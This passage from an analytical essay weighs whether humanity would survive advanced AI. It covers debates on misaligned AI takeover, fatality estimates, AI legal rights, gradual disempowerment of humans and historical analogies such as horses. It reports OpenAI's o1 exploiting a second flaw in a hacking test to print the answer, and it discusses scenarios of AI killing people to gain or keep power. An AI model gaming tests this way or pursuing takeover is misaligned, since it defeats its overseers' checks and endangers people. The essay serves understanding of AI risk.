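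People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight, even if they had a comparative advantage in something. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to get the $77 by selling Arnault a biscuit. Even if Arnault wanted the biscuit badly, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

Yudkowsky argues only that having $170 billion doesn't make Arnault, who could easily spend $77 on something he cared about, care. Likewise, an AI that wanted people to survive could keep them alive with far less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them use 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of that sunlight, though growing their food would take a lot more. People's survival therefore depends far more on whether the AI has any wish to keep them alive than on the size of the solar system.

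The argument also depends on at least one AI trying to capture all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks unambitious AI is less profitable, so companies will keep training systems to persist with harder problems. His example is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in which the computer it had to break into had failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test setup and used it to restart the target with a command that printed the answer. It was persisting at a task that people had set, which is much less ambitious than trying to capture a star's entire output. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one such AI. If a hundred superintelligences each settled for a few gigawatts and one didn't, Earth's survival would depend on the others stopping it.

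In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives further reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people. An AI that was already harvesting the Sun's energy could also harvest the energy in plants and animals. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and the first might find it easier to get rid of them than to watch them forever. Horses survived the car in small numbers because some people like horses. Soares thinks an AI that liked people would spare them in the same way, but he thinks getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

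### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the same arithmetic to argue for the opposite conclusion in the comments on Soares's post. If an AI had to give up almost nothing to spare people, it might do so even if it cared about them only slightly. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main sacrifice in sparing people would be time, because the AI would have to build its industry slowly enough to keep Earth habitable. He estimated that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

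Christiano observed that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, or about $100 a year, on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI's preferences might be just as mixed, particularly towards the civilisation that created it. He thought AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions, mostly for reasons other than indifference. For example, AI systems fighting each other might need to grab resources quickly, and a weak one might have to kill people to win.

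Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. But he expected such an AI to replace them with an improved version, much as people who love nature might redesign it to suit their tastes.

An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive might also not give up even a small share of its resources to do so. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay on how many people would die, one commenter compared the choice to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical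 one without them, and still prefer an extra galaxy to keeping people alive.

The essay's author, Ryan Greenblatt, replied that he meant a willingness to give something up, not a preference between otherwise identical worlds. He said that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This seems true of people, but whether it would be true of an AI depends on whether training gives it something like human reluctance or only a goal to maximise. Nobody can yet tell from the outside which a future system would have.

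### How many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, and there would be about a 25% chance of extinction. He counts altering someone's mind beyond recognition without their consent as killing them. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative, but they are unusually explicit about how people would die.

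| Route | Deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry makes Earth uninhabitable | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AI systems kill people to gain or keep power | 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| AI systems specifically want people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The figures for killing to gain or keep power assume that industry hasn't already caused extinction. Adding up the last column gives about 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. He thinks about 35% of people would die on average in the other 75% of cases, and that brings total expected deaths to

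$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 51\%$$

Slight concern for people matters most during industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. It might fail because the systems are racing each other, are too impatient to wait a month, or never get round to acting on it. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. The motive could be kindness, or the expectation of meeting aliens who would reward an AI for having kept people alive. Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25% to about 35%.

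People might survive but not live pleasantly. Greenblatt reckons that keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, and that storing them as computer simulations would take fewer still. An AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive might choose one of these options.

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argues that outcomes between disaster and safety are much less likely than Greenblatt thinks. Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, which leaves 8% for everything in between.

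He has several reasons for making the middle so small. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and then either they would win or the AI would have a reason to kill everyone. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, after which deaths rise sharply. He also compares AI catastrophes to fatal airliner crashes, roughly half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill about half. He admits the comparison is loose, and the point about resistance seems stronger. Levin adds that AI systems that defy people today often seem to behave irrationally, so a rogue system might not work out how little it would lose by sparing people.

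Levin's 29% and Greenblatt's 25% look similar, but they answer different questions. Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has happened, while Levin includes the chance that it never does. Levin also gives a figure of about 89% for expected deaths given a takeover. It follows from his other numbers if takeovers make up only the 29% and the 8%, and if the intermediate cases kill half of all people on average:

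$$\frac{0.29 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 0.5}{0.29 + 0.08} = \frac{0.33}{0.37} \approx 89\%$$

On the same assumptions, the chance of extinction or near-extinction given a takeover is 29/37, or 78%, about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction. But some of Levin's 63% could be bloodless takeovers. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were, expected deaths given a takeover would drop to about 70%.

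These estimates are personal judgements, and stating them more precisely wouldn't make them more reliable. But they show that two people who take AI takeover seriously can disagree about whether most people would survive it.

### Legal rights for AI as a basis for peace

If some AI systems won't care about people, another option is to give them a self-interested reason to keep peace with us. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can.

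They begin with a game in which each side can attack or hold off. An attack by people includes switching an AI off or retraining it, and an attack by AI means permanently disempowering or destroying humanity. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | AI attacks | AI holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People hold off** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

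Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think current law makes the dilemma worse because an AI is its owner's property and has nothing to lose by rebelling.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

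Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the preference for getting things sooner, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. This is true only up to a point, because if each trade is worth a fraction $r$ less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only about $3/r$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $r$ is below 0.06%. Most investors are patient enough for that if trades happen daily, which allows a discount rate of about 20% a year, but hardly anybody is if trades happen yearly. The chance that the other side attacks before the next trade also counts towards $r$, so mistrust alone could make attacking worthwhile. Even when trading is worth more, each side should still attack if it expects the other to.

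There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment that made Israelis more likely to vote for peace by giving them Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade. But in both cases, neither side could do all of the other's work more cheaply.

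The main limit on the proposal is that it depends on how much an AI gains from trading with people. If machines improved until an AI gained only 0.3 from each trade, it would take 16,667 trades to match the gain from an attack, and the AI would have to be ten times as patient. If it gained nothing from trade, attacking would clearly be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein accept this. They think comparative advantage could keep people useful for a long time, but that rights would make no difference to an AI strong enough to overpower humanity while losing almost nothing.

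Rights might also help an AI reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that AI systems would always lose something by attacking people. These measures might prevent conflict for a while. But trade protects people only while AI systems still have something to gain from them, and the survival claim is about what happens after that.

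### Dangers that AI could remove

The survival claim also has to count the dangers that AI would remove. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighed AI's benefits against its dangers in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society has to decide how long to use it. After $T$ years, expected welfare is

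$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $g$ is the growth rate, $c_0$ is what people consume today and $u$ is the welfare they get from it. It pays to continue until a year of life is worth $g/\delta$, or ten, times a year's consumption. Jones assumes that it is worth about six times as much today, and the figure rises as people get richer.

How long society should use AI despite the risk of extinction depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is about 4%. People would accept much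 more risk if AI also cured diseases, because the added risk of extinction would be offset by a lower risk of dying from disease.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, namely ageing. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 years by keeping everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's. Life expectancy then goes up as long as the chance of catastrophe is below

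$$1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

Waiting could make the technology safer, so this doesn't mean that rushing is best. But about 60 million people, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay has to cut the chance of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use.

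The calculation is very different if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would do them very little harm. The calculation also has little to do with whether humanity survives. Longer lives benefit individuals, but the species already survives 60 million deaths a year. AI would make extinction less likely only if it prevented something that could kill everybody.

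Engineered pandemics are a leading example of a risk that AI might reduce. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that they had a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. If AI removed that risk completely, humanity's chance of survival would rise by at most about three percentage points. If a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, a 13% chance of takeover would cancel that gain. AI might also increase the risk of a pandemic, since Salib and Goldstein report that even older models could explain to non-specialists how to make and release a dangerous virus.

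## Gradual disempowerment when institutions no longer need people

People could lose control without any AI system attempting a takeover, if companies and governments stopped depending on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. Its six authors include Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. They put the paper online in January 2025 and published a version that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position* (2025).

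### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI systems. An economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned. People steer them explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought.
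3. If the systems depend less on people, both kinds of steering get weaker, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. In the end they may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

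The second claim is the important one. Explicit steering, such as voting or cancelling a subscription, is easy to see. People also steer institutions implicitly, without anyone intending it. A hospital that needs nurses can't routinely do things that nurses refuse to do, even if no nurse ever files a complaint. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this kind of steering because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also makes their claim hard to test.

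The two kinds are connected. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold, and most people get their money from work.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to describe a circle in which people earn money by making things for others and then spend it on things others make. A shopper can buy coffee in almost any town because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to be paid, and the shopper has wages to pay them with.

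They describe the 60% share as remarkably stable for over a century, but the automation study discussed earlier found a marked fall between 1987 and 2019. Either way, the share is far from zero. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. AI systems might also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, leaving people with less say in how companies spend money.

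People could gradually lose power to AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Training a new specialist takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must follow minimum-wage laws and pay social security contributions for people, but not for software. Students may also avoid careers that AI seems likely to take over, which would leave fewer skilled people and speed up the switch to AI.

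### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues define culture to include beliefs and customs as well as art and media, and they think of it as evolving. Ideas compete, and the ones people copy survive. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes or money, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But every idea has needed living people to hold it and pass it on. A cult that persuades its members to starve dies out with them, and this dependence on people has limited how harmful a culture can become.

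AI could remove the limit, because AI systems can write, share and learn from material without people. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney lasted partly because language models could reproduce it so easily.

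Even if AI produced only things that people enjoyed, it could come up with new kinds of persuasion faster than anyone could learn to resist them. People have taken decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media.

### The state

Governments rely on their populations for taxes, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive to their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite his argument and expect AI to weaken the reliance in all three areas.

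If AI companies paid most taxes, governments would have less reason to keep the population educated and productive. Writers often compare this to oil states, and some call the AI version the "intelligence curse". Governments also rely on people to serve in the police and the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Autonomous weapons would have no family ties to the protesters, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens couldn't understand them without AI.

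Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much.

States do spend money on people they don't need. Many pay for the lifelong care of children who will never work, fight or vote. Those children have parents who do all three, so this spending doesn't refute the argument, but it shows how hard it is to tell how much of a state's good behaviour comes from need and how much from decency or law.

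### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, government and public opinion can do harm as easily as good, so a healthy government may not correct a bad economy, and public opinion may not correct a bad government. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, then use the profits to buy more influence.

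Using one system to repair another can also leave people more exposed. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income. People can buy what they want again, but they now live off a government they used to fund. Their security depends entirely on that government staying aligned with their interests, and it has less reason to do so now that it doesn't rely on their taxes. Similarly, a state that protects people from AI propaganda gains more power over what they read.

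Tom Davidson, an AI researcher who wrote a critique of the paper, wondered why the three systems wouldn't keep each other healthy, given that they start out fairly healthy. The links between them don't explain why they would decline instead. For the argument to work, AI must also push all three in the same direction at once, which is plausible if AI does the work better and more cheaply everywhere.

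### From relative to absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relatively disempowered people may be richer than anyone is today, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. Absolutely disempowered people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well but direct little of what the economy does | People can't afford land, energy or food |
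| Culture | Human art thrives on the margins | Culture makes no sense to people, or works against them |
| State | Elections continue but change little | People can neither understand the law nor resist the police |

They cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

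Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment, because when something is in fixed supply, what a buyer can get depends on their share of total wealth. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth, and AI-run companies that answer to nobody own the other 10%. People's wealth grows by 5% a year and the companies' wealth by 8%, and both reinvest everything. After $t$ years, people's share is

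$$\frac{0.9 \times 1.05^t}{0.9 \times 1.05^t + 0.1 \times 1.08^t}$$

The two sides have equal wealth after 78 years, when people are 45 times richer than at the start. After 200 years people are about 17,000 times richer, but they own only 3% of the total. If land prices have kept pace with total wealth, they have risen about 500,000-fold, so people's entire wealth would buy about a thirtieth as much land as it could at the start. The numbers are invented, and anyone who already owned land could refuse to sell it, but they show how people could become very rich in software and still be unable to afford land.

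From there, ordinary markets could lead to human extinction. AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials because they can use them more profitably. As people's share of spending shrinks, companies stop maintaining the supply chains that only people use, such as those for fertiliser or medicine. The government no longer needs its population and doesn't step in. Entertainment might stay almost free throughout. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how pollution, exhausted resources or war could kill whoever is left once industries can supply one another without people.

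This explains mass poverty better than it explains extinction, because people who grow their own food could survive the collapse of distant supply chains as long as they kept their land and the climate stayed bearable.

For everyone to die, people would also have to become too expensive to feed. Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated how many people an AI takeover would kill, put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of the world's output. That share would fall as the economy grew, unless land and energy prices rose just as fast. Another participant in the discussion answered that investors would prefer companies that spent nothing on people. This is a good reason not to rely on corporate charity. But governments can tax every company at once, so the danger depends on governments failing too.

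### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues' two degrees of disempowerment differ in how much people lose, while Bales's three forms differ in the kind of loss. In domination, AI has illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the power to build a good life, and in disenfranchisement, they lose influence over where civilisation goes.

Bales's categories fit gradual disempowerment well, although he writes about takeover and sets aside the possibility that the world becomes too complex for people to shape. Relative disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement, absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation, and domination might never happen.

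He suggests that AI systems would have most reason to dominate people in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to control people but weak enough to want human labour or fear human interference. More capable systems would gain little by ruling people. This is mildly reassuring about takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose protection precisely because they are no longer useful. Bales also notes that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard against extinction, since people who care whether humanity survives currently make many of the important decisions.

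### Whether a few people would keep control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He accepts that wages would disappear, but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. People with money would also decide which films and ideas succeeded.

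He also can't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose power, since truthful AI systems could tell them what was coming. He thinks there are coherent stories in which everybody loses power even though AI is aligned, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that it is hard to invest in the right things while technology is transforming the economy. In 2025, for example, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Property and taxation also depend on the state to enforce them, so a population living on investments and transfers would rely on the state even more. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. The reply was that people today can fall back on wages if they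 lose their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

Kulveit also doubted that money would give people control over culture, because culture shapes what people want to buy. He pointed out that people in India and Pakistan with very little money influence American political discussion through anonymous accounts.

In his most important reply, he says he expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, not the people who nominally run it. He thinks the head of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it, and compares this to British officials acting in the name of a king who doesn't give the orders. Davidson asked why those leaders wouldn't notice and change the AI systems' goals. One answer was that they might knowingly accept a bad deal, such as a century of wealth and power before AI took over. Everyone who accepted such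 a deal would put pressure on their rivals to do the same.

Davidson seems right that it would be hard for everyone to lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. But if a dozen people kept control, the other eight billion could still lose nearly all of their power. Whether everyone or nearly everyone loses power matters more for the survival claim, because those dozen people would presumably keep at least themselves alive.

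Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AI that doesn't seek power but spends over 99% of the resources it handles on worthless aims of its own. In his scenario, flattering AI outsells truthful AI, and more and more people accept AI replacing humanity. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But it depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years, and he doubts it would, because millions of AIs doing research at over 100 times human speed could be trying to fix the problem.

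### Living off property

Matthew Barnett, who helps run Mechanize, compared humanity's future to retirement in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on 31 January 2025. Retired people don't work, but many live comfortably on savings, investments and state benefits. Barnett also pointed out that each person is already far weaker than everyone else combined but doesn't live in fear of robbery, because the law protects them. The law could keep protecting people when AI systems are collectively much stronger than humans.

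In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which people would lose much of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making, but without violence or catastrophe. He therefore accepts relative disempowerment but denies that it has to become absolute.

One participant in the discussion asked what would make superintelligent AI obey such laws, since chimpanzees could never have passed a law to keep people out of their forests. The participant also asked whether people would earn as much on their investments as AI systems earned on theirs. If not, AI systems would eventually own nearly everything, as in the example of 5% and 8% growth. Barnett could reply that people would still be rich, but their wealth would be little help if they had to buy or rent land.

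The comparison with retirement also overlooks that retired people live among workers who staff their hospitals, pay taxes towards their pensions and hope to retire under the same rules. If everybody retired, no human workers would have a stake in those rules.

Barnett's point about the law is stronger. AI systems that traded with each other would probably want secure property too, and violating people's property rights might make the rules less reliable for everyone. But a legal system can protect some owners well while excluding others, so this protects people only if the AI systems expect to lose something by excluding them.

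### AI that warns and advises people

In his objection, Greenblatt assumes that developers can cheaply align an AI system with one person. Powerful people could then ask it whether a new way of running their company or country would leave them powerless. If it said yes, they would choose something else. They wouldn't need to cooperate, because shareholders and politicians already want to keep their power. Greenblatt does worry that some people would use AI to take power from others, but he considers that a different problem with different solutions.

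One of the paper's authors called this a good objection that the paper hadn't addressed directly. He answered that competition might stop people from acting on the warning. If an AI tells a company's owners that their industry is heading for disaster and they stop alone, they may only lose their customers to a rival. Everyone would have to stop together, and nobody knows how expensive that would be to arrange.

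Another defender of the argument said that a company whose managers spent days considering advice before making a decision would lose to one whose AI decided in seconds. Greenblatt replied that the owners could let AI run the whole company, as long as they decided how to spend the profits.

The same defender then proposed a simple model with two groups. The first group asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible within a week. The second asks for the same thing but requires that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, the first one wins, and its people are no longer in charge.

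Greenblatt questioned why only one group would survive. He also thought that keeping people in charge would set a group back only once, while his opponent seemed to think it would do so continually. Suppose two groups start out equally rich, and only the second keeps people in charge. If this makes the second group lose half its resources once, it will still be half as rich as the first a century later. If it makes the second group fall behind by 1% every year, it will be 37% as rich after a century and less than 1% as rich after five centuries. People could keep a good deal of influence in the first case but almost none in the second.

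Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that most AI systems would serve individuals, because companies and governments build and deploy them. One reply described a hypothetical user whose AI adviser tells him that he is losing his influence and that only a drastic reform of government would help. But government-aligned systems are monitoring the adviser, so it won't explain how to achieve the reform and offers him mental health advice instead.

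Even an AI that faithfully serves one person can take power away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simulated grid worlds containing an AI assistant, its user and a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and serve its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the settings, compared with 27% when the assistant tried to give its user as many options as possible. More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. Grid worlds are much simpler than economies, but the result gives reason to doubt that everyone would keep their influence if everyone had a loyal assistant.

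### Resistance

Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist the switch to AI to lose out to people who don't. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but new technology has often caused conflict. People also react to what they expect. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise change politics before AI could replace everyone.

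Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, but that doesn't mean people would win. Resistance would be most effective early on, while companies still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. If people waited until AI had replaced both, they would have to rely on votes and property, which would weaken if the gradual disempowerment argument is right.

### Measuring human influence

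Researchers would need to measure people's influence to find out whether any of this is happening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest measuring the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether people can understand them.

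For individuals, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several mathematical measures of power. One averages how well a person could do across many possible goals. Its weakness is that it counts luck as power. A person whom AI showers with gifts would score highly even if nothing they did made any difference. Another measure, called empowerment, asks how much a person's actions affect what happens next:

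$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

Here $A$ is the person's action, $S$ is the resulting state of the world, and $I$ is how much information one carries about the other. Empowerment is the largest value of $I$ the person can reach by changing how they choose among actions. If four buttons reliably lead to four different results, pressing them gives a person two bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons start producing the same result, this drops to about 1.6 bits. But the measure ignores what people want, so four unpleasant choices score as highly as four good ones.

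According to Chin and colleagues, a person or group can stay in control only if it can set and change its own goals. It also needs a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and helpers whose goals fit its own. People could therefore lose control while keeping their formal rights. For example, voters might keep the right to dismiss a government but be unable to find out what it was doing.

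The disempowerment of individuals might also add up to a society-wide problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how teams of people and AI systems could produce work that reflects human values less well than work by people alone. If the teams were also more efficient, they could still win most of the business, and important work would gradually come to reflect human values less.

### What the argument needs

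The argument needs more assumptions to predict a worse outcome. For most people to lose leverage, AI has to replace them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and institutions have to treat people well partly because they need them. The AI systems don't have to be misaligned. Davidson, Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree about much else, but none of them gives a reason to think ordinary people would keep the leverage they now get from their work.

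For humanity as a whole to lose control, even the people with the most money and authority have to become unable to use them. This claim is the weakest part of the argument if AI systems reliably obey particular people. It is much stronger if the systems serve institutions that nobody really directs, or if they are slightly misaligned and competition forces everyone to use them anyway. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this loss of control. They have shown that this could be true, but they haven't described in detail how a well-informed president or company owner would end up powerless.

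The loss must also be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of human influence and the loss of any means of reversing them as separate steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Davidson argues that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond, and AI could help them do it. Recovery becomes doubtful if losing influence over the economy, culture or the state also weakens people's influence over the other two. The case for permanence depends more on that claim than on how capable AI becomes.

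One wealthy owner, functioning government or sympathetic AI system could be enough to prevent human extinction by choosing to keep some people alive. It would need enough resources to support them and the ability to protect them from everyone else and from damage to the planet.

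## Historical comparisons with groups that stopped being needed

Owners and governments have sometimes had to decide what to do with people or animals they no longer needed. The survival claim describes a position in which nobody needs any human being for anything. Horses, the citizens of oil states, pensioners, conquered peoples and kings have each been in a partly similar position, though no group has been in exactly that one.

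### Horses

For most of the 19th century, new machines increased the demand for horses. A horse pulling a canal barge could move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, but people responded by shipping far more goods. Railways replaced many long-distance coaches. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

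Engines then became able to do almost everything a horse could. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, counted almost 26 million horses and mules in the United States in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that the number of tractors on American farms rose from 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million over roughly the same period. The decline in horses and mules also sped up, with their numbers falling by 44% in the 20 years to 1940, 46% in the next ten years, and 57% in the eight after that.

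The economist Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that human labour would lose its central place in production just as horses had. He didn't think lower pay would prevent this. In Commonweal's summary of his argument, smaller oat rations might have delayed the tractor but wouldn't have stopped it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but they still needed stables, vets and a lot of the farmer's time.

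Leontief's forecast has failed so far. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly stayed well below that since. This is only mildly reassuring, because by 1900 predictions that horses would become obsolete had also been failing for a century, and machines later replaced most working horses.

Most of the horses didn't die violently, at least at first. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor and stopped breeding new ones. In 1940, the number of horses and mules killed in federally inspected slaughterhouses equaled 6% of the number that disappeared from farms. By 1956 the figure was 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. A human population could also shrink through falling births without anybody dying early, but people, unlike horses, decide for themselves whether to have children.

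The historian Matthew Lowenstein uses horses as a proof of concept for existential risk from AI. He argues that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them. An AI mildly fond of people might make the same choice. Fondness did save some horses. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA* puts the number of US horses at 6.65 million, about twice the 1958 figure, although the two counts use different methods. Most are used for sport and recreation. Thoroughbred breeders registered about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024).

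Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that people might do better than horses did because people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Ownership alone wouldn't help everyone, since the poorer half of most societies owns around 5% of the wealth, but people can vote to share wealth more widely. Alaskans voted two to one to put part of their state's oil revenue into a fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014.

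### States that live on oil

Many oil-rich governments share much less. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses these governments as a model for what AI might do to politics. It argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in money and because people can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by oil gets little in return for schools or hospitals, so it builds fewer of them.

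*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and fight its wars, and the oil eventually runs out. The paper suggests it would be a warning sign if taxes on AI companies reached the share of government revenue that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%), because governments would then have started to depend on AI instead of people. By comparison, all corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022.

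The Democratic Republic of Congo is one of the essay's weaker examples. It has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and 73.5% of its people live on less than $2.15 a day, but minerals still in the ground don't pay for a government. Petroleum is also the only resource that researchers have consistently linked to less democracy, according to Michael Ross's *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015).

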